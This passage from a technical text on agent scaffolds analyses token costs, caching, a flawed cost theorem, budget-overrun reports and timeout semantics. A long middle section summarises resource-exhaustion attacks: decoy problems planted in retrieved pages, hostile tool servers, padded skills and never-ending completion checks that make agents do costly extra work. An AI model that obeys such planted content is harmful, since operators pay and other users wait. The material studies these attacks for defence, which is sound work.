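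A strict JSON parser rejects the truncated mail because the closing brace is missing. A parser that adds missing quotation marks and braces would instead produce a value of the right type, and the customer would receive a mail that reads "Your par". If a format has no closing mark, the parser can't detect the truncation, so it would read a refund of 1500 cut off after two digits as a refund of 15.

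Truncation can also leave no answer at all, since reasoning tokens usually count towards the cap. In a second experiment, Yao gave six models up to ten calls for each of 423 programming tasks. The models submitted their work through a tool whose schema blocked submissions in the wrong format but could not ensure that a model had tokens left to submit anything. About 46 of the 2,538 runs (1.8 percent) crashed because reasoning used up the whole output allowance of a call. Claude Sonnet 4.6 accounted for 74 percent of these crashes, so roughly 8 percent of its runs failed this way. Yao had already left GPT-5.5 out of the first experiment, partly because it often spent the entire cap on reasoning and returned no content.

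*BEAVER* counts a reply that reaches the cap as complete. With a cap there are finitely many possible replies, so an exact calculation eventually finishes, whereas without one the bounds may only approach the true probability. This choice suits a deployed program that has the same cap and uses truncated text as it stands. *BEAVER*'s experiments used caps of 16 or 32 tokens, much shorter than most deployed programs would allow, and the results may not hold for longer replies. In its toxicity test, a reply fails if any beginning of it is toxic, so a higher cap can only lower the probability of passing. A prompt certified as risky at 32 tokens is therefore still risky at 1,000, but one certified as safe may not be. A higher cap can raise the probability of passing a test for valid JSON, because more replies have room to reach their closing brace.

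## How token costs add up over a run

An output cap on the support agent's 20 calls does not limit their input. Because the agent resends its history, the provider charges for most of the text many times. Over a long run, this repeated input usually costs more than everything the model writes.

### The quadratic formula

Suppose the first prompt has P tokens and each step adds k tokens to the history, counting both the model's reply and the tool result that follows it. The first call then has P input tokens, the second has P + k, and the third has P + 2k. Over N calls,

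```
total input  =  P + (P + k) + (P + 2k) + … + (P + (N − 1)k)
             =  NP + k × (1 + 2 + … + (N − 1))
             =  NP + k × N(N − 1)/2
```

The second term grows with the square of the number of calls, so doubling the number of calls in a long run roughly quadruples the input.

If the support agent's instructions and ticket take up 3,000 tokens and each step adds 2,000, a run of 20 calls has

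```
20 × 3,000  +  2,000 × 190  =  60,000 + 380,000  =  440,000 input tokens
```

If every call used as many tokens as the first, the total would be 60,000. The last call has 41,000 input tokens, nearly 14 times as many as the first. With a growing history, the earlier budget of 50,000 tokens runs out on the seventh call instead of the 13th.

The figure of 2,000 tokens per step is realistic. For *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) recorded about 4,300 sessions in which 43 developers used the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. The context grew at almost every call, by an average of 1,719 tokens in Claude Code and 1,838 in Codex. The number of calls is much harder to predict. According to *ACEM* (2026), a cost model for software agents, one task can trigger 5 to 30 calls. In the *TraceLab* sessions the average was about 80, and one session in a hundred had more than 1,100. The median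 session cost $0.61, but the average was $9.70 because a few very long sessions accounted for much of the spending.

In *Unfinished-Bench* (2026), which measures how often agents break rules, input tokens grew faster than the number of model calls. In one set of tasks, the median run made 18 calls and used 255,000 input tokens. In a condition that made agents more persistent, the medians were 40 calls and 934,000 tokens, whereas proportional growth would have given about 567,000 tokens. This is only a rough check of the formula, because the agents may also have worked differently in the two conditions.

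The quadratic term comes from resending the history, which some tasks do not need. In *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra chains of 16 mathematics problems, each of which used the previous answer. Resending everything took 35,124 input tokens per chain, and the model solved 67 of 70 chains. Sending only the answer that the next problem needed, with a check on each step, took 3,217 tokens, and the model solved all 70. A support agent's history is harder to trim this way, because its scaffold has no way to determine in advance which earlier message a later step will need.

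The total cannot keep growing quadratically, because every model has a context window, the largest context it accepts. If the window holds W tokens, N calls have at most N × W input tokens. With a window of 200,000 tokens, the support agent's 20 calls have at most 4 million. This limit is about nine times the figure of 440,000, but unlike that figure, it holds however long the replies and search results are. When the context nearly fills the window, some agents replace the history with a summary, and the context starts growing again. Zhu and colleagues found this in 9.7 percent of sessions. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services* that a limit on each request does not limit the session's total, which keeps rising as long as the calls continue.

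### Tool results that stay in the context

Steps rarely add equal amounts. If the history gains a₁ tokens after the first call, a₂ after the second and so on, the formula becomes

```
total input  =  NP  +  (N − 1)a₁ + (N − 2)a₂ + … + 1 × a_(N−1)
```

Suppose the support agent's first search is too broad and returns an extra 50,000 tokens of order records. These stay in the context for the other 19 calls, which adds 19 × 50,000 = 950,000 input tokens and more than triples the run's total input, to 1.39 million. The same extra records returned after the 19th call would have added only 50,000 tokens, because the agent would send them only once.

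Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) use the term "persistent billable state" for tool output that a scaffold keeps and that is billed again on later calls. *Persistent Billable State* is mainly about tools that inflate their output on purpose, but unintentionally verbose output has the same effect. To measure the cost of keeping output, they ran 12 tasks with models from the providers Groq and Mistral under three policies. The first kept every tool result in full, the second replaced old results with a note of where they came from, and the third replaced them with short factual summaries produced by ordinary code, without a model call.

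When later steps did not depend on the old results, keeping everything cost more than deleting or summarizing them. On Mistral, it cost 35.9 percent more than deletion and 30.0 percent more than summaries. On Groq, it cost 22.3 and 21.2 percent more. These figures include the providers' discounts for repeated input, so the difference in tokens was probably larger.

On the versions of the tasks that needed earlier results, agents whose old results were deleted completed 2 of 12 with each provider, compared with 10 and 11 of 12 when they had summaries. Lu and colleagues found a sharper effect in synthetic agent transcripts, where removing any one early observation cut the success rate from 100 percent to at most 1 percent. A scaffold therefore cannot control token costs just by deleting old results. Summaries look much better, but the code that writes them has to select the facts that matter,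 which was easier in these constructed tasks than it would be in a company's mailbox.

The proof about the recipients of mail survives any of these policies, because it does not depend on which history the model saw.

### What prompt caching changes

Providers reduce the cost of repetition with prompt caching. After processing a prompt, the provider keeps the intermediate results for a while. If the next prompt begins with exactly the same tokens, the model can continue from the stored results, and the provider charges less for the repeated tokens. Caching works well for an agent that only appends to its history, because each prompt begins with the previous one.

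Zhu and colleagues list Anthropic's mid-2026 prices for Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.8 as $5 per million ordinary input tokens, $6.25 for tokens written to the cache and $0.50 for tokens read from it. In the support agent's run, each token enters the cache once. The last prompt contains all 41,000 of them, and the other 399,000 input tokens are repeats:

```
without caching:  440,000 at $5.00 per million     $2.20
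with caching:      41,000 at $6.25 per million     $0.26
                + 399,000 at $0.50 per million     $0.20     total $0.46
```

Caching cuts the input bill by almost 80 percent, but the run still has 440,000 input tokens. A token budget therefore runs out at the same call as it would without caching, and the context window fills just as quickly. *FlowPlan* (2026), a system for reducing the token use of coding agents, states that caching can lower the monetary cost but not the number of tokens processed. The cached tokens still count as processed, but the provider does less work on them. When Lu and colleagues ran a small open model on a laptop graphics card, a prompt of 65,536 tokens took 48.1 seconds without a cached prefix and 0.21 seconds with one.

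The cost also remains quadratic in the number of calls, with a smaller coefficient. Over 200 calls, the same agent would process 40.4 million input tokens. Writing new text to the cache would cost $2.51, and reading old text from it $20.00. Cache reads also account for much of the cost of real sessions. Zhu and colleagues estimate that cached input made up 59.5 percent of the total cost of their sessions, and output only 11.2 percent. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* that cache reads were the largest expense in every phase of Claude Sonnet 4.5's work on 500 programming tasks.

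The discount depends on the time between calls, because providers discard cached text after a period without use. In the sessions that Zhu and colleagues recorded, cache misses began to appear after pauses of more than 5 minutes, and after an hour almost every call missed. If the support agent waits overnight for a manager's approval before its last call, that call's input costs about 26 cents instead of about 3.

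Caching makes a typical run much cheaper but can raise the highest possible bill. Unless the provider promises that the cache will hold, a guaranteed cost limit has to cover the case where every call misses the cache and writes its whole prompt again at $6.25 per million tokens. The support agent's worst case for a run of this size is then $2.75, compared with $2.20 with caching turned off.

### A cost theorem for agent loops

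Liu's calculus λ_A includes a theorem about the cost of a loop. For a loop limited to n steps,

```
cost of the run  ≤  n × (largest cost of an oracle call)
```

where an oracle is anything that the calculus treats as a black box, either a model or a tool. Liu applies this to an agent with a limit of 20 steps and a model that costs $0.01 per call, and concludes that a run costs at most $0.20.

If "largest" refers to the calls that the run actually makes, and there are at most n of them, the theorem holds by arithmetic, since n costs cannot add up to more than n times the largest. For example, if the support agent makes its 20 calls without caching, only input is counted, and the first call costs one cent, then the last call costs 13.7 cents. The limit is therefore $2.73, and the run costs $1.47. Calculating this limit before the run requires knowing how large the context may become.

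Liu's formula instead takes the maximum over the oracles in the program text. The support agent's text contains one model call, which runs 20 times at 20 different prices, but the $0.20 example assigns it a single price. As a forecast for this agent, $0.20 is too low by a factor of seven. The growth is part of λ_A itself, because its step rule appends the tool's result to the state that the next model call receives.

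Caching makes the forecast much more accurate for a short run. If the first call still costs one cent, 20 calls with caching cost about 24 cents, slightly more than the forecast maximum of 20 cents. But 200 calls cost about $12, and the forecast is $2.

The proof also assumes that each step makes at most one oracle call. This conflicts with Liu's definition of a step, which has seven phases, including a model call and a tool call. Twenty steps can therefore make 40 oracle calls, which would cost $0.40 at one cent each. The paper's evaluation uses the higher number, predicting a maximum of 40 calls for a 20-step research agent that made 15, and the accompanying text gives $0.40 as an example of a guaranteed limit. The evaluation compares numbers of calls, so it does not test whether the price per call stays fixed. The cost theorem is also missing from the paper's list of results checked in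 the proof assistant Coq.

To fix both problems, the limit should be n times the combined cost of the most expensive possible model call and the most expensive possible tool call. The cost of that model call should be calculated from the longest context the scaffold can send.

Agents are poor at predicting how many tokens they will use, so their estimates are a weak substitute for a limit. Bai and colleagues asked eight models to inspect a programming task and predict how many tokens they would need. The correlation between predicted and actual use was at most 0.39, and every model tended to guess too low. Input tokens were usually harder to predict than output tokens. Part of the difficulty is that cost varies between attempts at the same task. When a model attempted a task four times, the most expensive attempt cost about twice as much as the cheapest on average.

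### Retries and delegation

The formula counts one request for each call in the program. Retries add requests, and they multiply when several layers of software retry independently. If the scaffold tries each call up to three times, and so does the library it uses to contact the provider, one call can become nine requests. In the worst case, where every call takes nine requests and the provider charges for all of them, the support agent's 440,000 input tokens become 3.96 million. A late retry also uses far more tokens than an early one, since repeating the 20th call takes 41,000 input tokens and repeating the first takes 3,000.

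Sometimes the agent itself retries in the same conversation, with its failed attempts still in the history. Continuing a failed run for another 20 calls brings the total to 1.68 million input tokens. Starting over instead brings it to 880,000, but the agent loses whatever it had learned.

Delegation can reduce costs for the same reason. Suppose the support agent gives half of its work to a sub-agent, which runs as a second loop with its own history, and each makes 10 calls. If the sub-agent also starts with 3,000 tokens and returns only a short answer, each loop uses 120,000 input tokens, for a total of 240,000 instead of 440,000.

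A step limit applies to only one loop at a time. If the support agent can start a sub-agent of its own size at each of its 20 steps, a run can involve 21 agents and 9.2 million input tokens. If the sub-agents can do the same, it can involve 421 agents and 185 million input tokens, even though no agent exceeds its limit of 20 steps. In λ_A, a sub-agent would be a tool, and the "largest cost of an oracle call" would have to include all the tokens the sub-agent uses.

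The calculus has a further gap when an agent delegates to itself. Liu's proof that a loop with limit n takes at most n rounds assumes that the loop body calls itself at most once per round. An ordinary loop does this, but the type that λ_A requires of a loop body does not enforce it. The following body calls itself twice:

```
λself. λx.  self (self x)
```

The program has the required type, and each round starts two loops with limit n − 1. This gives a total of 2^n − 1 rounds, or 1,048,575 for a limit of 20. The program still terminates, but it exceeds the limit on rounds, and also the limit on cost if each round makes a model call.

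### A catalogue of budget overruns

In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) collected public reports of agents that spent more than their users intended, partly to motivate a Rust library for limiting such spending. The reports come from 21 open-source projects, each with at least 1,000 GitHub stars. Each project also had either a setting to limit cost or tokens, or a problem report whose title mentioned runaway spending. Khan searched the projects' problem reports for words such as "budget", "infinite loop" and "runaway", examined 167 candidates and kept 110.

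Of these 110 entries, 63 are confirmed overruns from 2023 to 2026. Another 28 are cases where a maintainer acknowledged a missing or broken safeguard, 14 are requests for new budget features, and 5 are borderline. Khan sorted all 110 by mechanism:

| Mechanism | Entries |
|---|---|
| Retry loops | 27 |
| Missing or wrong cost information | 22 |
| Growth of the context | 13 |
| Growth of stored data | 13 |
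| No budget feature in the framework | 12 |
| Delegation to several agents | 11 |
| Provider settings silently ignored | 6 |
| Images and other media | 6 |

Retries, context growth and delegation together account for 51 of the catalogue's entries, nearly half. In one case, a Claude Code user spent $235 in four days because of a loop in the code that summarises the history. In another, a monitoring component sent a model up to 2 million tokens in one call. The largest reported loss, about $2,150 from a single user, dominates the catalogue's total.

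Two people classified the entries independently, and Khan reports their agreement as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.837 for whether an entry was a fixed bug, an unfixed bug, a maintainer's statement or a feature request. It was only 0.44 for the eight mechanisms, so the counts in the table are rough. The figure of 63 also has weaker support than the 0.837 suggests, because Khan derived it from a separate grouping that the two raters did not score.

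Khan also tested whether limits on steps can replace limits on spending. In a reproduction of one of the retry loops with a spending cap of $0.0054, frameworks that only counted steps spent ten times the cap or more with some providers. We would expect this from the formula, since a step has no fixed price.

The catalogue shows that overruns recur in independently developed projects, but Khan says it does not support an estimate of how common they are. Khan chose projects and reports because they involved budget problems, and the catalogue excludes closed-source products and losses that nobody reported publicly. As a partial check, Khan selected 20 agent projects by popularity instead of budget keywords and found candidate reports in 12 of them, though only one person classified this sample. Neither sample counts the runs that stayed within budget, so neither can be used to calculate the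 share of runs that go over.

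## Inputs that raise cost and leave the answer unchanged

The overruns in Khan's catalogue came mostly from bugs and missing limits, but an attacker can also cause overruns. Certain texts make a model or an agent do far more work than its task needs, and often the task still succeeds. A customer can get the right answer, or every email can go to the right address, with only the cost and the delay unusually high.

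Suppose a specification Φ describes a correct reply, and an ordinary call returns the value v at cost c and time t. The attack changes only the cost and the time:

```
ordinary call:    (v, c,  t)      Φ(v) holds
attacked call:    (v, c′, t′)     Φ(v) holds, and c′ is much larger than c
```

The two calls are identical once their costs and times are erased. A proof of Φ is still correct after the attack, and a run-time check on v still passes, so neither detects the attack.

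### Sponge examples and what followed

In 2020, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues described sponge examples, inputs built to make a neural network use as much time and energy as possible. Their starting point, quoted in *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020), was that "different inputs of the same size" can take very different amounts of time and energy to process.

An input can increase a model's computation without changing its answer in two ways. First, it can split into more tokens than another input of the same length or lead the model to generate a longer output. Second, it can reduce activation sparsity, the share of units that output exactly zero. In many networks, a unit outputs zero when the sum of its inputs is negative, and some chips save energy by skipping multiplications by zero. *Energy-Latency Attacks* (2025) explains that an input that leaves fewer zeros increases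 the number of operations.

*Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, a survey by Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), reports that sponge examples often raised the energy use and latency of language models about thirtyfold. In a test on a cloud translation service, sponge examples raised the response time from 1 millisecond to 6 seconds. Most of the effect on language models came from the number of tokens.

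The sparsity mechanism now looks weak for ordinary networks. A later study that Gu and colleagues cite could not reproduce the original results on image models and found an energy increase of at most about 3 percent. Common graphics processors also generally do not skip zeros. Raptis and Stratigopoulos (2026), in *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs*, note that the number of multiplications in a conventional network hardly depends on the input. They instead attacked spiking networks, whose units send brief pulses and use energy mainly when they do. The attack raised the work per input by 1.5 to 2.6 times and left at least 98 percent of the predictions unchanged. Cinà, Demontis and colleagues (2022), in *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning*, showed that an attacker can also build the loss of sparsity into a model during training, so that every later input uses more energy.

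The token mechanism has become much stronger, because models now reason at length before answering and agents call them many times per task. Gu and colleagues group it with attacks on other kinds of system under the name intermediate-work amplification. In these attacks, some stage inside the system receives more tokens, reasoning steps, candidate objects in an image or other items than it would from an ordinary input of the same size. The attacker doesn't send more or longer requests, so limits on request rate and message size don't help.

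The survey measures such attacks by an amplification factor:

```
cost of the attacked input  /  median cost of comparable ordinary inputs
```

Published factors for cost increases use different denominators. The reported ratio of 286.7 for an attack called ReasoningBomb is the length of the output divided by the length of the attacker's prompt. Compared with ordinary queries, the attack increased token use by 6 to 7 times.

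Even a correctly calculated factor depends partly on the deployment. If an attack always drives the reply to the output cap, the factor is the cap divided by the ordinary reply length. With a cap of 16,384 tokens, that is about 82 for an application whose replies average 200 tokens and about 8 for one whose replies average 2,000. According to a count cited in the survey, 1,370 of 1,455 public translation models had a cap of 500 to 600 tokens, far above the length of a typical translation.

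### Hidden reasoning about an unrelated problem

*OVERTHINK* (Kumar, Roh et al., 2025) studies applications that give a reasoning model text from outside sources, such as web pages. An attacker places an unrelated problem in a page that the application is likely to retrieve. The model works on the problem in its hidden reasoning and then answers the user's question normally. The operator of the application pays for the extra tokens, and the user, who often pays a flat subscription or nothing, has little reason to suspect anything.

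In the paper's notation, a call on question q and outside text z returns reasoning y_r and an answer y_a. The attacker looks for a text z* that will

```
maximise    the expected length of y_r
subject to  y_a staying close to the answer that the original text would give
```

The effect of these inputs is almost exactly what a value-only abstraction omits. The abstraction keeps the answer, which must stay the same, and erases the cost, which the inputs are chosen to raise.

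Reasoning tokens increased 13-fold on the FreshQA question set, 46-fold on SQuAD and 12-fold on MuSR. The answers to SQuAD's questions are in a supplied passage, so an ordinary run probably needs few reasoning tokens, which would make the ratio large. In tests on coding agents, the attackers placed the problems in code, documentation or instruction files, and reasoning tokens increased up to 17-fold.

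It is also hard to guess from a text how much reasoning it will cause. Across three models, problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad took an average of 8,923 reasoning tokens, while one type of simple puzzle took 21,080. The puzzle would cost about 3 cents at $1.50 per million output tokens, which Kumar and colleagues give as the 2023 price of GPT-3.5, and $5.69 at $270 per million, their price for GPT-5.5 Pro.

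An output cap limits this attack if it counts reasoning tokens, because all the extra work happens within one call. A limit on the length of the visible answer would not reduce that work. Gu and colleagues draw the same distinction between an admission cap, which limits the work entering an expensive stage, and an emission cap, which limits the results leaving it. When a model generates tokens, one cap does both only if it counts every generated token.

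### Chains of calls that stay within each cap

A cap of M tokens per call allows nM tokens over n calls, so it doesn't bound a run unless n is also limited. *Beyond Max Tokens* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that exploits this through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets agents use tools on external servers. The attacker controls one such server and makes the agent call it several times, writing a long argument for each call, before returning the same result as an honest server.

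The experiments covered six models and two sets of tasks that normally need a single tool, with 261 and 203 queries. Each generation was capped at 16,384 tokens. Mistral Large had the largest increase, averaging 57,255 output tokens per query instead of 87, which is the 658-fold increase in the paper's abstract. The smallest increase for any model and task set was about 65-fold. Llama 3.3 averaged 81,830 tokens on one set, equal to about five replies at the cap, and still completed 96.2 percent of the tasks, compared with 98.1 percent without the attack.

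The paper calls the figure of 658 a cost per query, but it is a ratio of output tokens. At $30 per million output tokens, an increase of that size would raise the price of a query's output from about a quarter of a cent to $1.72. The ratio also leaves out the input that the agent resends. Suppose the support agent makes ten calls and an attacker gets every reply to fill a cap of 16,384 tokens. The replies contain 163,840 tokens, and resending the earlier replies with each new call adds 737,280 input tokens, even though no reply exceeds the cap.

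The runs took place in a simulator adapted from an existing agent framework. In *Clawdrain*, Dong and Lu (2026) tested a similar attack on OpenClaw, a working agent program, with three commercial models and real billing. The median cumulative input was 2.74 to 16.40 times that of ordinary requests. These factors count input and the simulator's count output, so they are not directly comparable. The deployment probably also explains part of the difference, because OpenClaw sends its standing instructions, list of skills and tool descriptions with every call, which gives even an ordinary request a large input.

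In the real deployment, the models could also avoid some of the work. Some wrote a short script to produce the long text the attack called for, which saved output tokens. Others used many tokens on trial and error. In all these cases, each call sent the growing history back to the model, and failed runs could also use many tokens.

### Skills that add plausible work

A skill is a package of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that a coding agent loads when a task seems to call for it. Users can install skills that strangers wrote. In *SKILLBLOAT*, Zheng and Chen (2026) rewrote 50 real skills to ask for additional checks, reports and revisions that all looked like ordinary care. They tested each rewritten skill on one task with four combinations of agent and model.

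The best amplification found for each task averaged between 5.42 and 10.15, depending on the combination. In three of the four combinations, the agents completed slightly more tasks with the rewritten skills than with the originals, as judged by a model. For Codex with GPT-5.5, the share of completed tasks fell from 94 to 88 percent. The most detailed example is a request to sort the entries of a meditation log into four categories. It cost $0.21 with the original skill, for 3 commands and no file edits, and $5.41 with the rewritten skill, for 28 commands and 10 file edits.

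These averages use the best attack on each task, dividing the most expensive of about 20 attacked runs by the average of three ordinary runs. Token use varies considerably between attempts at the same task, so the maximum of 20 runs would exceed the average of three even if the skills were harmless. This could hardly explain a factor of 5 or 10, but the true effect of a typical rewritten skill is smaller than these averages. An average of ratios also gives a cheap task as much weight as an expensive one. The total cost of all 50 tasks with GPT-5.5 rose from $133.34 to $464.31, a factor of 3.5, although the average amplification in tokens was 6.0.

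Zheng and Chen then tested a proxy between the agent and the model that stopped each run once its total output reached twice that of the ordinary run. This cut the average amplification to between 1.24 and 1.39. But the agents completed only 48 to 68 percent of the tasks, compared with 76 to 94 percent in ordinary runs without a limit.

The limit contained the bill as intended, but the attacker's extra work used up the allowance before the agent had finished the user's work, so an attack meant to raise cost kept the user from getting a complete result. The experiment applied the limit only to rewritten skills, so it does not measure how many honest runs such a limit would interrupt. It would interrupt some, since an honest run can also need twice its usual output.

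### Honest tools and an unfinished condition

The attacks so far need a tool or skill that gives the agent pointless work. *OverServe* (Yu, Mamo and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which every component behaves as documented. The victim is a company that sells an agent by subscription and pays for its model calls. A customer adds a tool that reports whether a background process, such as synchronising a staff directory, has finished, and asks the agent to confirm that it has before stopping. The tool's reports are true, but if new changes keep arriving, the process never finishes and the agent keeps checking long after it has done the actual task.

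In one example the agent made 5 calls when the directory was quiet and 42 when changes kept arriving, an increase of 8.4 times. All the checks on the original task passed in both cases. Control runs with a similar pair showed that the parts do little separately:

| Condition | Median calls |
|---|---|
| Original request, with the extra tool available | 4 |
| Both parts, no new changes | 5 |
| Request to confirm completion, without the tool | 7 |
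| Both parts, ten changes and then none | 37 |
| Both parts, changes throughout | 40, the limit on the run |

Five tool scanners raised no alarm on any of 22 such tools, and the most sensitive of four research detectors flagged 6. This is unsurprising, because each tool matches its description and every call to it ends. Verifying the tools one at a time would give the same result. The excess comes from a loop that ends only when an external condition is met, which may never happen.

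Across five sets of business tasks and four models, the geometric mean increase was a factor of 10.3. The largest was a factor of 93.88, from 29 to about 2,722 requests, in the AppWorld test environment. The tasks were selected, the background processes were simulated, and some of the figures compare the largest attacked run with a median ordinary run. The experiment's own limit determined several of the figures. For example, one agent went from 5 calls to 200, a factor of 40, because the experiment stopped it at 200.

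A value-only proof can help here, though not with hidden reasoning, because it can count calls. But the limit must apply to the calls that raise the cost. The AppWorld runs were limited to 60 interactions with the environment, so 2,722 requests means an average of at least 45 per interaction.

The number of calls can also overstate the cost. In a matched comparison, Yu and colleagues found that the median total of input and output tokens rose by a factor of 8.70. When they counted the repeated part of the history only once, as a rough approximation of perfect prompt caching, it rose by a factor of 1.62.

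### When higher cost becomes a system failure

Gu and colleagues object to reading amplification factors as measures of danger. A factor describes one component, whereas a failure happens to a system, and a large factor may have no noticeable effect. Their simplest argument concerns deadlines. Suppose a job normally takes time T, a share f of it in one stage, and an attack slows that stage by a factor A. If the stages run one after another,

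```
new time    =  (1 − f) × T  +  A × f × T
            =  T × (1 + f(A − 1))

deadline D missed only if   A  >  1 + (D/T − 1) / f
```

The threshold depends on the stage's share and on the slack D/T, which are not properties of the attack. For example, one attack on a self-driving car's camera system made the object-tracking stage 453.8 times slower but the whole system only 28.4 times slower.

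If the support agent makes 20 calls of 3 seconds each and the company promises a reply within 5 minutes, then T is 60 seconds and D/T is 5. An attacker who can slow only one call has f = 1/20 and must slow it by a factor of more than 81 to break the promise. An attacker who can slow every call has f close to 1, because the scaffold's own code takes almost no time, and needs a factor of only about 5. Dilution therefore protects an agent much less than a camera system with many heavy stages, unless the attack reaches only a few calls.

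The other conditions in the survey also concern the system around the model:

- **Headroom.** The attack cannot exceed the caps already in place. If the support agent's replies average 500 tokens and the cap is 2,000, slowing every call gains at most a factor of 4, which is below the threshold. This assumes that the number of calls and the time per token stay the same.
- **Clipping.** A cap or timeout turns delay into lost work, as in the test with rewritten skills. In another experiment, a chain of models with limits and filters had to choose between a collapse in throughput and discarding 96.7 percent of its data.
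- **Accumulation.** Some systems keep the extra items, so a single input has a lasting effect, as a long tool result does in an agent's history.
- **Sharing.** If several users depend on the same machine, the delay may fall on someone other than the person whose request caused it.
- **Fallback.** A late result may cause a crash, a safe stop or a handover to a person. Attacks on robots make this difference physical.

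Sharing can make a modest increase serious. In the simplest model of a queue, with one server and random arrivals, the average time from arrival to completion is s/(1 − ρ), where s is the average service time and ρ is the fraction of time the server is busy. Suppose an attack multiplies demand by 2.16:

```
ρ from 0.20 to 0.43:    1.25s  →  1.76s             1.4 times as long
ρ from 0.40 to 0.86:    1.67s  →  7.35s             4.4 times as long
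ρ from 0.50 to 1.08:    2.00s  →  no finite average
```

The factor of 2.16 comes from a real experiment in the survey. Small devices answered easy inputs themselves and sent uncertain ones to a shared server, and the attack made nearly every input look uncertain. The 99th-percentile waiting time for other users rose by a factor of 2.26 to 12.8, depending on how the requests arrived.

The survey's argument is convincing for deadlines and availability but weaker for money. A fivefold slowdown that still meets its deadline may not harm the user, but the provider charges for every extra token. Slack in the schedule and a good fallback do not reduce the bill. Of the conditions above, only a cap limits it directly, and Gu and colleagues warn that an attacker can stay within every local cap and still overload the whole system. They propose accounting for the total across all stages, which in an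 agent would mean reserving the cost of each call from one shared budget.

Few studies report the share f, the ordinary time T, the deadline or the fallback, so readers can't tell from a published factor whether their own system would fail.

### Whether batching protects other users

*Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) examines how requests that share a language model server affect one another. A server generates tokens for many requests at once, in a batch. In older servers, a batch ended only when its longest reply did, so one very long reply delayed all the others. Modern servers use continuous batching, which admits a waiting request as soon as any reply in the batch finishes. A very long reply then occupies one place in the batch, while new requests continue to enter the other places.

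In one experiment, an 8-billion-parameter model ran on one graphics processor with a batch size of 16, and 50 to 75 percent of the requests were hostile. Other users waited only about 3 to 5.7 percent longer for the first token of their replies. Each later token took about 7 percent longer, because the server reads the stored intermediate results of all running requests at every step, and the long replies account for more of that memory traffic.

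A bound in the paper explains the small effect on the first token. If B is the batch size, one hostile request adds on average at most

```
time to read the hostile prompt  /  B
```

to another user's wait. With a prompt that takes 0.8 seconds to read and a batch size of 16, this is 0.05 seconds. The length of the hostile reply does not appear in the formula.

The bound holds only if the server's load is below 1 − 1/B of its capacity, here about 94 percent, and it has memory to spare. Long replies can use up the memory because every token of a running request stays there until the request ends. If the first request in the queue then doesn't fit, the server stops admitting new ones, even small ones that would fit. It may also evict partly finished requests and redo their work later. When Wang and colleagues deliberately kept a server in this state, other users waited up to 742 times as long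 for their first token as under ordinary load. Attacks on tool chains may bring a server closer to that point, since Zhou and colleagues measured peak memory use of 35 to 74 percent of the space for stored results with 25 queries running at once.

Batching also protects only the requests running alongside a slow one. In the attack of Kumar and colleagues, the slow request comes from an innocent user whose question led the application to a poisoned page. That user waits for all the extra reasoning, however well the server isolates other requests, and the operator pays for it.

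## Timeouts, deadlines and calls that never return

A call to a language model may never return, because a connection can fail silently or a server can crash with the request still in its queue. A scaffold that waits for the reply will then wait forever. Its proof still holds unless the proof includes a claim that the program will finish.

### Partial and total correctness

A program is partially correct if its result is right whenever it finishes. It is totally correct if it also always finishes. A program that loops forever is partially correct for any specification, because it never returns a wrong result.

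The weakest precondition wp(S, B) requires that S finish with B true. A companion notion, the weakest liberal precondition wlp(S, B), requires only that B be true if S finishes. For `havoc` the two are the same, because `havoc` always finishes. Setting B to "true" exposes the assumption:

```
wp(havoc reply, true)  =  ∀x. true  =  true
```

In words, the call is certain to return. This certainty comes from the proof rule, with no evidence about the provider behind it. A more honest model lets the demon choose between returning some value and hanging:

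```
wlp(call, B)  =  ∀x. B
wp(call, B)   =  (∀x. B) ∧ false  =  false
```

Proofs of partial correctness, such as the one about recipients, still hold after this change, but every proof of total correctness fails because no precondition can guarantee that the call returns. Some verification tools prove termination by default, so if an engineer models the call as `havoc`, the tool may report that the program is totally correct, which is true only if the provider always replies.

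### A timeout as a further outcome

The usual remedy is to stop waiting after a fixed time. The call then returns either a string or a special value, `timeout`:

```
wp(call with timeout, B)  =  (∀x. B)  ∧  B with "timeout" in place of the reply
```

Total correctness is possible again, but the proof must also show that the scaffold does something acceptable when it has no reply. A carelessly written support agent would treat a missing reply like a truncated one, stopping and filing the word "timeout" as the closing note. The call types in FIDES and λ_A cannot represent a missing reply, but the call type of Zhou and colleagues can.

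The time limit has to cover the whole call. Many network libraries restart the clock whenever data arrives, which works poorly for replies that arrive token by token. With such a library, a server that sends one token every 10 seconds never exceeds a 15-second limit, even though a reply of 16,384 tokens would take more than 45 hours.

A limit on each call also does not automatically meet a deadline for the run. If the company promises an answer within 5 minutes, 20 calls can take 15 seconds each, with no time left for searches, mails or retries. It usually works better to fix the deadline when the run starts and let each call wait for

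```
min(60 seconds, deadline − now)
```

A slow call can then use time left over from faster calls, and retries cannot extend the total wait. But the scaffold now branches on the clock, so the proof has to cover what the scaffold does when time runs out, as it did for the token budget.

### Two mails that both pass the guard

Timeouts on tool calls are more dangerous, because tools change the outside world. Suppose a developer has put the guard into the only function that can send mail, and has added a retry:

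```
send_guarded(to, body):
    if to ≠ author:  return "blocked"
    repeat at most 3 times:
        result := mail_server.send(to, body), waiting at most 10 seconds
        if result ≠ timeout:  return result
    return "unknown"
```

One run goes as follows:

```
 0 s   the scaffold sends the request
 2 s   the server delivers the mail, but its confirmation is lost
10 s   the scaffold stops waiting and sends the request again
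12 s   the server delivers the mail a second time and confirms it
```

The customer receives two copies, which matters if the mail contains a voucher. Both sends passed the guard, and every recipient still equals `author`, so the original theorem is true. A theorem that each request sends at most one mail would be false, though a verifier could easily "prove" it by assuming that a send either succeeds and reports success or fails and does nothing. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) calls a tool atomic if its response accurately describes what happened. For a tool that isn't atomic, the demon should choose the effect and the response separately, so that the false proof fails.

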